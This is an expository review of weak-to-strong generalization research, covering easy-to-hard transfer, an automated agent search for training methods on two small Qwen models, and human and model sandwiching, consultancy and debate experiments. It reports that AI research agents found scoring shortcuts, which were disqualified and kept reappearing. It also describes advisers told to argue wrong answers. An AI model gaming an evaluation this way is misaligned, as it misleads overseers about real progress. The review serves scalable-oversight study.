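| Summaries | Human-like conversation | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 41% |

These PGRs are higher than OpenAI's, but they measure the quality of written responses rather than accuracy at predicting preferences. The harmlessness results are also uncertain, because a score of about 61% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the student's gain. The gain on human-like conversation is much larger, so it is more convincing.

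Training the supervisor on helpfulness data appears to make no difference in the first two rows, but the students in the shifted experiments had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden the harm.

### Safety, toxicity and legal questions

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) argue in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* that yes-or-no benchmarks differ too much from the work alignment requires. They tested models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series on three tasks closer to that work. But two of the three are still yes-or-no classification, and the models are very small.

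For the safety task, the smallest GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 medium at identifying unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, a PGR of 0.18. The researchers then trained several supervisors on different random samples of the data and combined their votes. This raised the student's score to 0.754, but the supervisor's rose more, to 0.731, so PGR fell slightly to 0.17. The researchers call the student's improvement significant, but a gain of 0.004 is small enough to be noise.

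The safety data also has a possible shortcut. The 6,421 unsafe prompts came mostly from two existing benchmarks. These had too few safe prompts, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write safe and useful ones. A classifier could do well by recognising ChatGPT's style, and a high score would then be weak evidence that it understands danger.

The toxicity task is the only one of the three that requires the model to generate text. The researchers trained models on continuations of web text that an automated tool had scored as non-toxic, then measured the average toxicity of the models' own continuations. The supervisor scored 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200, where lower is better.

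The paper gives the PGR for toxicity as 0.373, but this appears to be the share of the gap that remained. The student closed 0.037 of a gap of 0.059, which is a PGR of 0.63. The result is therefore better than reported, though it fits the weak-to-strong design poorly. Ye, Xiao and Hui note that larger models aren't much less toxic than smaller ones, so the "strong" model has no obvious hidden ability for the labels to bring out.

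The legal task comes from LegalBench, a benchmark of 162 tasks. The model decides whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question. The student beat its supervisor on this task too, but judging relevance involves much less reasoning than applying a law to a set of facts.

### Several skills at once, and answers the model must write

An assistant learns many skills from its supervisors, and faulty labels for one skill might damage another. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this on eight datasets covering grade-school maths, reasoning about time, planning, fact-checking, commonsense, logic and two kinds of science question. Four Qwen1.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, served as supervisors and students. The models had to write their answers, which counted as correct only if they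 matched the reference exactly.

A student trained on weak labels for all eight skills did about as well as separate students trained on one skill each. When the researchers replaced the labels for some skills with worse ones from a smaller supervisor, or removed those skills from the training data, scores on the remaining skills barely changed. This is reassuring if supervision is worse for some skills than others, but it also means that good labels for maths won't make up for bad labels for planning.

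With the 0.5B supervisor, students recovered roughly 30% of the gap. Zhou and colleagues raised this to about 50% by filtering the weak labels. They trained a reward model to prefer answers that the supervisor and student agreed on over answers that only the student gave, then used it to choose which weak labels to keep. The filter helped much less when a 4B model supervised a 7B one, perhaps because most of the labels were already correct.

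They also trained a fresh copy of the student on the student's own answers. These labels were more accurate than the supervisor's, yet the copy did worse than a student trained on the supervisor's labels. Mixing both sets of labels helped, but still didn't match the supervisor's labels alone. EleutherAI had found no consistent change from a similar procedure on yes-or-no tasks.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the student's answers. Another possible reason is that a model can easily learn the mistakes of a copy of itself, because those mistakes come from the pretraining both models share. It may find a different model's mistakes harder to learn. If so, less accurate labels from a different model can train it better than more accurate labels from its own copy.

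Other results on written answers are mixed. Label refinement worked on maths and database queries, but training on weak maths solutions has sometimes drawn out very little of the student's ability. Anthropic's 2026 work on small Qwen models also covers chat, maths and coding. So far, the evidence that students beat their supervisors is much more consistent for judging answers than for writing them.

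### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

A supervisor who makes mistakes on hard problems may still label easy ones correctly. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model on correct labels for easy problems and test it on hard ones.

Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured success in a way that resembles PGR:

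supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained score − unsupervised score) / (hard-trained score − unsupervised score)

If a model scores 50% on hard test questions with no supervision, 66% after training on easy data and 70% after training on hard data, then training on easy data has recovered 80% of the gap between the unsupervised score and the score after training on hard data. Hase and colleagues found recoveries of 70–100% and concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than researchers had thought.

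These figures aren't comparable with a PGR of 46%. PGR starts from the supervisor's score, whereas this measure starts from the score of a model not trained on the task, so some of the recovery may come from learning the task's format. Even so, easy data sometimes beat hard data when the hard labels were noisier or more expensive to collect.

Hase and colleagues raise several doubts about their own results. Which questions counted as hardest depended on the measure of difficulty. The recovery may begin to fall when the difference in difficulty is large enough. People had already answered all the hard questions, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

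Later work has supported the doubt about large gaps in difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard a question is from which test-takers answer it correctly. It sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels and trained models of several families and sizes. Transfer was limited, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and fell significantly as the difference in difficulty grew. Reliable labels should therefore help most with problems slightly harder than the ones supervisors can check.

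The training method also matters. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, note that models fine-tuned to write solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones. They trained a verifier, a model that scores solutions, on easy maths problems, then used its scores to train a model to solve hard ones. This method used human answers for only the three easiest of five difficulty levels, yet it beat both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on final answers, which used human answers for all five. This fits weak-to-strong experiments, where judging an answer seems to transfer better than producing one.

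*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of procedural tasks such as planning. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on more complex instances, and reinforcement learning did best. Transfer was harder when the same procedure appeared in a different form, so success on more complex versions of a problem doesn't mean the model has learned the procedure in general.

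In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did as well after training on only the easier data as after training on all the data. The paper's explanation is that the models were too small to learn much from the hard examples. A small model can therefore recover 100% of the supervision gap without generalizing well from easy to hard data, because training on hard data gave it nothing extra. Replicators should check that the hard-trained model does well on hard questions before interpreting this percentage.

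### When the supervisor doesn't know the data

The supervisors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* labelled data unlike their training data. In one experiment, AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then labelled versions with one of 19 kinds of corruption. The student was a classifier on top of a frozen DINO model, as in OpenAI's image experiment. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

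The researchers also used datasets in which the shift comes from how people collected the data. The table gives accuracies with plain fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs for images and three for text.

| Task | What changed between supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
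| Tissue images | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewers | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Medical exam questions | Indian exams to US exams | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% |

Qwen2.5 0.5B supervised Qwen2.5 7B on the review task and Meditron-70B, a model specialised in medicine, on the medical task. On the image tasks, the ceiling was far above the supervisor, so the student had plenty of ability that the weak labels failed to bring out. The text students outperformed their supervisors, but the medical result means little. If the questions have four options, guessing gives 25%, so the supervisor knew almost nothing about the US exams.

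The choice of supervisor also matters more under a shift. Twenty supervisors that differed only in their random seed varied much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data, so a replication with one supervisor could overstate or understate the result. The researchers used this variation by training the student with several supervisors at once. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. On the three shifted image tasks, average PGR rose from 2% with one supervisor to 10% with a simple average of three and 16% with learned weights. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without seeing any correct labels.

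### When the labels follow a misleading cue

A supervisor can also learn to rely on the wrong feature of its training data. If most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. The background is then a spurious correlation, a cue that usually accompanies the label but doesn't determine it. The few photographs of cows in deserts form a minority group, on which the cue gives the wrong answer.

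Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this problem with linear regression. If the student has plenty of weak labels, and it and the supervisor represent the cue in unrelated ways, their theorems imply that the student's gain is proportional to

(*p* − 1) + *s* × [(*t* − *w*)² − (*u* − *w*)²]

*w*, *u* and *t* are the minority group's shares of the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. The number *s* measures how sharply the cue separates the groups, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how much the supervisor's features mix the cue with what matters. The gain is largest when *u* equals *w*, and shrinks with the square of the difference between them.

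Suppose *p* is 2, *s* is 20, the supervisor's data had 40% minority examples and the test data have 50%. If the student's data also have 40%, the formula gives 1.2. If they have only 10%, it gives −0.6, and the student does worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it gets. The student learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's training examples, and that average is most accurate when the mix of those examples matches the supervisor's data.

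The experiments used five pretrained image models on four datasets, training only the final classification layer. In one dataset, the background tends to match the type of bird, and in another, age tends to match gender. When the supervisor and student trained on equally unbalanced data, the student beat the supervisor on all four datasets. The gain shrank as the researchers made the student's data more balanced.

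That last result is surprising because balancing the data usually reduces a model's reliance on a misleading cue. Here, balancing only the student's examples means the supervisor labels more photographs of the kind it gets wrong, and the student learns from those labels. A developer who can't retrain a biased supervisor could therefore make the student worse by giving the supervisor a more balanced sample to label.

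Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes the student less for confidently disagreeing with a label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and didn't require knowing which examples belonged to the minority. All of the tests were on images, so it is unclear whether the method works for language models.

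### Why some tasks work better than others

One explanation is that a student does well when pretraining has already given it a clear representation of the concept. In Yao and colleagues' checkpoint study, the accuracy of a linear probe predicted weak-to-strong performance better than pretraining loss did. This shows that a student improves on one task, harmlessness, as its representation of harmlessness improves. It doesn't show why the same student recovers 46% of the gap on SciQ and 4% on BoolQ. Testing whether the explanation holds across tasks would require fitting probes on many tasks and checking whether those with the best probes also have the highest PGR.

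A second possibility is that some supervisors make mistakes that are easier to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's models by flipping some correct labels to create artificial sets, each as accurate as the real supervisor's labels. In one set, they flipped the labels the ceiling model was least sure about, and in another, those it was most confidently right about. The students' results varied enormously, even though all the sets were equally accurate.

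Random mistakes in the labels did little harm. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, most labels on any kind of question are still right, and the student has no pattern of errors to learn. Its performance often kept improving throughout training, instead of rising and then falling as it often does with a real supervisor's labels. This fits the squared-error theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024), under which a student gains from the mistakes it can't reproduce.

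This is the best-tested explanation, because the researchers changed the errors and kept everything else the same. It is only a guess that reward modelling goes badly because a supervisor's errors about preferences are unusually easy to copy, since the experiments with artificial labels show that error patterns can matter but not which tasks have harmful ones.

The "correct" labels might also be noisy. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so a reward model's test score partly reflects arbitrary choices. But random noise in the test labels can't by itself explain a low PGR. If a share *e* of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* will score

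*e* + *a* × (1 − 2*e*)

When 20% of the test labels are wrong, true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% for the supervisor, student and ceiling are measured as 62%, 68% and 74%. PGR is still 0.5, but it is less reliable because the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12.

Noise in the labels that train the supervisor and the ceiling model is harder to analyse, because it can lower both scores. Systematic errors could do more damage. For example, if raters consistently favour longer answers, the student may learn that preference from the supervisor and would score higher on the test for it. Researchers could check this by having several people label each comparison in a public dataset, then measuring PGR separately for the comparisons they agree on.

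## An automated search for better methods on two small Qwen models

Most studies of weak-to-strong training methods could try only a handful of ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents, all copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, wrote and tested training methods for two small Qwen models. The best method recovered 97% of the performance gap on a chat task. The team then tried one of the new methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

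### The models and the tasks

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They chose this pair because the gap in ability was wide and each training run took under two hours. The student is larger than its supervisor and also belongs to a much newer generation of Qwen models.

The team built three yes-or-no tasks. In the chat task, the model decides which of two responses is better. In the maths and programming tasks, it decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and another that doesn't.

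| Task | Source of training data and familiar test | Source of shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, collections of rated responses | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models |
| Maths | DAPO-Math-17K, a training set of maths problems | The 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a programming collection | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

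The supervisor here labels the kind of data it was trained on, and only the test data is unfamiliar. This shift is milder than the one in which plain fine-tuning made students worse than their supervisors, because there the supervisor had to label unfamiliar data.

Wen and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts that let a model score well without understanding the task. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't do well on coding by judging how hard a problem was. They used only the chat task for the search, because it was the hardest to solve by shortcuts, and kept maths and coding for testing the finished methods.

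### Seven days of tuning and 800 hours of search

Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published approaches:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own untrained answers
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

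They also tried simply prompting the student, with a prompt Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2 on performance gap recovered (PGR), and the best result on chat was 0.23.

Some of these methods depend very little on the supervisor. Wen and colleagues allowed any technique that draws out the student's ability without correct labels, even if it doesn't rely on generalization from weak ones. A student that ignored its supervisor and answered well from its own knowledge would get a high PGR. Burns and colleagues measured the student's response to weak labels, so these scores measure something broader.

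Each agent worked in its own computing environment, with the baseline code but no correct labels for the training or test data. It sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. According to Anthropic, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets.

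The search took five days and 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000 in computing and Claude usage. Without the different starting points, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, but they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. The result is better evidence that the published methods could be improved a lot on this task than that agents are better researchers than people.

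### Estimating how far to trust each label

One of the discovered methods scored 0.78 by estimating how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example. Wen and colleagues call it EM Posterior, after expectation-maximisation, a way of alternating between guessing hidden answers and refitting a model to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, A or B, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. Three prompts and two orders give six readings of its preference.
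2. Record four facts about each example: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether supervisor and student agree.
3. Use these facts to estimate the supervisor's error rates on examples of that kind.
4. Combine the student's preference with the weak label to get a new probability that A is better, and make uncertain cases less extreme.
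5. Train the student on the new probabilities, use its predictions to estimate the error rates again, and repeat once.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Let *q* be the probability that A is better according to the student. Let *t* be the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and *r* the chance that it picks A when B is better. If the supervisor picks B, then

probability that A is better = *q*(1 − *t*) / [*q*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)]

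Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8 but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is unreliable on such examples (*t* = 0.65, *r* = 0.40), the result is 0.70, so the label lowers the student's probability only slightly. If the supervisor is very reliable (*t* = 0.95, *r* = 0.05), the result is 0.17, so the label reverses the student's answer. The confidence loss also blends the two models' answers, but it uses the same weight for every example, whereas here the weight depends on how reliable the supervisor seems to be on that kind of example.

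The method has no correct answers to use, so it estimates *t* and *r* by finding the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, given the student's preferences. This means it measures the supervisor's reliability against the student's preferences. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement makes the supervisor look more reliable, so the method should help less for pairs of models whose errors overlap heavily.

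### Choosing which labels to keep

Another method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75 without changing any labels. It discards half of the examples and trains the student on the rest, with the weak labels as they are. To choose the examples, it runs each one through the untrained student and records the internal activations, which place similar examples close together. It then gives each example four scores:

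- how well a simple classifier can predict its weak label from the activations, when the classifier trained on other examples
- the share of its nearest neighbours that have the same weak label
- how close those neighbours are
- whether the supervisor was moderately sure of the label, ideally at a probability of about 0.89 for its chosen answer.

The method puts the scores on a common scale, takes a weighted sum and keeps the top half, with equal numbers of each answer. All the training labels come from the supervisor, and the student's own knowledge affects only which of them it sees.

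EleutherAI built a similar filter on the same two kinds of probe, and it did worse than plain fine-tuning overall. Overlap Density may do better because it drops far more examples and uses two more scores. But EleutherAI tested its filters on many datasets, while the agents kept adjusting theirs to do well on one.

It is also unclear why the filter should help so much. If a supervisor always prefers longer responses, its mistakes follow a pattern that a classifier can learn, and neighbouring examples will tend to share them. The first two scores would tend to keep those examples and remove random-looking mistakes, which did students little harm in Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial labels.

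### What the other methods used

Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, but not the one that scored 0.97. The five differ greatly in how much they rely on the student's own knowledge.

| Method | PGR on chat | Use of weak labels | Use of the student's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | One training pass, and weights for the examples | Finds answers that reverse when the two responses swap places |
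| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Evidence, discounted by estimated error rates | Supplies an initial opinion on every example |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | All training labels | Chooses which examples to keep |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | All training labels, with the confident ones first | None beyond ordinary training |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | Starting labels, which the student then revises | Softens the labels that it finds hard to learn |

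The consistency search begins with a probe that looks for a direction in the student's activations corresponding to the better response. The weak labels determine which end of this direction means "better". After one training pass, the method makes random changes to the student's LoRA weights and, without using any labels, moves towards changes that make its answers confident and consistent when the responses swap places. The method runs the whole process with 16 random seeds and averages the results after removing outliers.

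Such averaging could inflate the PGR. Averaging many trained copies of a model usually improves accuracy, whatever labels they learned from. If the ceiling is a single model trained on correct labels, some of the student's apparent gain comes from averaging, which would have raised the ceiling too if applied there.

The confidence curriculum is much simpler. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. One of the researchers' baselines also trained on confident labels, and none of the baselines scored above 0.23. It is surprising that a different training schedule could triple that score. Either the baselines were much further from their best settings than a week's tuning would suggest, or some of the gain is specific to this test set. Someone with a single graphics card could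 test this without repeating the agents' search.

### Maths and coding

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked on the maths and coding tasks. They allowed changes to settings such as learning rates but not to the methods themselves. The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic describes as double the researchers' baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding.

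Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which are much weaker on code than on maths. Any method that uses the student to correct its supervisor works best when the student already knows a lot about the task, and can make results worse when the student doesn't.

The maths result is the best evidence that the search found a real improvement, because overfitting to the chat test set couldn't by itself produce a high score on maths. The maths score may still be slightly too high. If the researchers used PGR on the maths test set to choose the method's settings for that task, they were selecting the most favourable results there too.

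The coding result is harder to interpret because the shifted test contains harder problems than the training data. A PGR of 0.47 could mean that the method works less well on code, or that it works well on easier problems and less well on harder ones.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset of comparisons between chat responses. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by half a point, which was within the noise.

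The two accounts differ on which method was tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, "one of" the agents' top-performing ideas. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. EM Posterior scored 0.78 on chat, so it can't be the method that scored 0.97. The technical account is more specific and is probably right. If so, the experiment did not test the best method on a production model.

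Wen and colleagues blame the student's initial preferences. On the production data, the base model's preference for one response over the other was too slight to correct many labels. Under the EM Posterior formula, if the student gives both responses a probability of 0.5, the chance that the supervisor picks A is (*t* + *r*)/2. A reliable supervisor with *t* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.1 then picks A half the time, and so does one that guesses at random. The method can't distinguish the two, so the new labels are little more than softened copies of the old ones.

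The researchers suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew because they asked it only for a single-letter answer, A or B. They did not try letting it reason before answering or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full responses. A better way of asking might make the method work, but nobody has shown that it does.

Wen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they used. Good ideas may also fail because a model is too small. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the four-billion-parameter student but might work on a more capable one.

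### Evidence from larger models

A later study had more success when it tested its methods on larger models, though it addressed a different problem, with no weak supervisor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents worked on small open models, and the best methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

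Chen and colleagues had the agents improve several benchmarks at once, usually three to five, and scored them by the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. This fits the idea that searching on a single chat task encouraged methods that work only on that task. Wen and colleagues had recommended using several datasets in future searches.

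Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and chose one that needed only about 2,400 training examples. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that this solution closed 65% of the measured gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that automated search can work at production scale. But because the agent searched on the large model directly, it remains unclear whether methods found on small models also work on production ones.

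### How much of the 0.97 to believe

The agents could submit unlimited predictions and received a test-set score for each submission. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The best score on such a set is usually partly due to luck.

At two hours each, 800 hours is enough for about 400 training runs. If 400 equally good methods had independent errors with a typical size of 0.05 in PGR, the best-scoring method would appear roughly 0.15 better than it was, far less than the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The overestimate could be larger, because the typical error may exceed 0.05 and the agents built on each other's winning methods, so luck could accumulate over many rounds. The improvement is very probably real, but 0.97 is probably too high. A new chat test set that nobody had used in the search would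 give a fairer figure.

Some agents also found shortcuts that raised their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts, and agents kept finding new ones after the team changed the environment to block them. Limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

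Shifted test sets didn't reliably reveal these shortcuts either. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the shifted tests, because those tests contained the same patterns. Testing a method on a different task is a stricter check, so the transfer results on maths and coding are more informative than the shifted chat results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite the experiment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) as an example of agents optimising against a measure of alignment. They say people still have to do the difficult parts of such research, including judging whether the agents are gaming the measure and whether the results hold in other settings. They also argue that optimising research for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Disqualifying the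 shortcuts that researchers found therefore offers only limited reassurance about the remaining entries.

Anthropic describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because success is measured by a single number. Calculating that number requires correct answers, which the agents never trained on. But the server used those answers to score every submission, so the answers guided the search. People supervising a model on work they can't judge would have to rely on methods chosen on other tasks.

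Anthropic has released the code, datasets and baselines, but no outside group appears to have published a rerun as of early October 2026. Repeating the whole search would cost thousands of dollars and produce different methods each time. It would be cheaper and more useful to test the published methods on several new datasets and another pair of models, fixing the settings in advance and scoring each method once. If the confidence curriculum still beat plain fine-tuning by a wide margin, researchers would have a better method at almost no extra cost.

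## Sandwiching with a small model in the human's place

In a sandwiching experiment, unlike in most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor can get help from the stronger model before deciding, so the result depends on how well the supervisor uses that help. The earliest such experiment used people as supervisors. Researchers have since replaced them with models, and the smallest models have often gained nothing from the help.

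### People with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often got them wrong. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. The questions came from MMLU, an exam benchmark, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the full text, to find what they needed.

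The researchers hired ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. Guessing would score 25%. One person on each task scored too high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) to count as a non-expert, so the results cover only the other eight.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
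| Assistant alone, answering at once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than its best score alone on both MMLU and QuALITY. With unaided people as the floor and experts as the ceiling, the PGR formula gives 55% on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rough because nobody had measured how well experts do on it.

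Participants developed their own ways to check the assistant. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and requested quotes they could find in the story. They learned to trust its answers about history but not its arithmetic.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every question, so they could see which of these strategies worked. Someone supervising a superhuman model would not have that feedback. The assistant also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and when the group's combined vote gave an answer about 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

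### Three ways to make a stand-in weak

In 2022, Bowman also proposed artificial sandwiching, in which a limited model takes the person's place, as a faster way to try out ideas for supervising models. Trying a new idea this way takes hours, while a human study takes weeks to set up.

Using a smaller model is one way to imitate a person who lacks the knowledge or skill to do the task. But the model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. It may lose track of a long argument that most adults could follow, or share mistakes with the larger model because both learned from similar text.

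Another way to create the gap is to hide information from the stand-in, such as a story that only its adviser can read. The stand-in can then be just as capable as the adviser. This setup imitates a manager who relies on a report because they can't read all the documents behind it. It doesn't cover work that is too hard for the supervisor to follow, since a single quote from the story may settle the question.

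A researcher can also limit time, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute rule. The nearest equivalents for a model are a short context window, which lets it see only part of a long text, and a ban on reasoning before it answers. These limits imitate a reviewer who has too much to read, but not one who couldn't solve the problem even with unlimited time.

However the researcher limits the stand-in, the stronger model also needs a reason to mislead it. If the stronger model always does its best to help, the stand-in should copy its answers, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. In most experiments, researchers therefore instruct the stronger model to argue for the wrong answer some of the time.

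### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

Researchers usually compare the following procedures on questions with two possible answers. The stand-in is called the judge.

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and both answers and picks one without help. If the experiment hides a text from the judge, a second version lets the judge read it, and the score there is the best to hope for.

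**Consultancy.**

1. The researcher assigns one adviser an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time.
2. The adviser argues for it.
3. The judge asks questions and the adviser replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer.

**Debate.**

1. The researcher assigns opposite answers to two advisers, usually copies of the same model.
2. Both write an argument at the same time, without seeing what the other is writing.
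3. In later rounds, each reads the earlier arguments and responds to them.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

An invented question shows the difference. A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, and the judge must decide whether the final price is lower than the original or the same. In a consultancy, the adviser assigned "the same" argues that equal percentages cancel out. The judge asks what the second 20% is a percentage of, and the adviser replies that both changes apply to the price, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A judge that can't do the calculation may accept this. If the researcher runs the question again with an adviser defending "lower", the same judge may accept that too.

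In a debate, the opponent can rebut the bad argument by showing that a price of 100 rises to 120, and that 20% of 120 is 24, which leaves 96. The judge then has to check only one multiplication and one subtraction. But if the judge treats the transcript as a disagreement between two confident experts, it may still choose at random.

Because half of the advisers in a consultancy argue for the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is

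(share of correct advisers it believes + share of wrong advisers it rejects) / 2

A judge that believes every adviser scores 50%. One that believes 90% of correct advisers and rejects 30% of wrong ones scores 60%.

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the same judge scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. The score rises because the judge sees fewer mistakes, even though it is no better at spotting them. Debate therefore looks much better when compared with assigned consultancy than with open consultancy. Comparing with direct answering shows whether the advice helped at all.

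### When the judge can't read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the judges weak by withholding information rather than by using small models. The judges answered QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. GPT-4-Turbo was the adviser, and the model judges included GPT-4-Turbo itself, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

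Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and the advisers could write at most 900 words in total, so that length alone couldn't sway the judges. A tool marked quotes that appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Each debate was judged twice, with the advisers' order swapped, because model judges tend to favour an adviser based on where it appears in the transcript.

| Procedure | Model judges | Human judges |
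|---|---|---|
| Direct answering without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and that score, and consultancy closed about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and using a second model to choose the version most likely to convince the judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the advantage of defending the true answer grew with their skill, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The researchers selected arguments without using the correct answers and did not train the advisers by rewarding them for misleading the judge.

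Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps beyond this setting. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 as judges. On three tasks, the advisers could see an article that the judge could not. Debate beat direct answering on these tasks, as it had in the earlier study, but did not beat letting the judge read the article.

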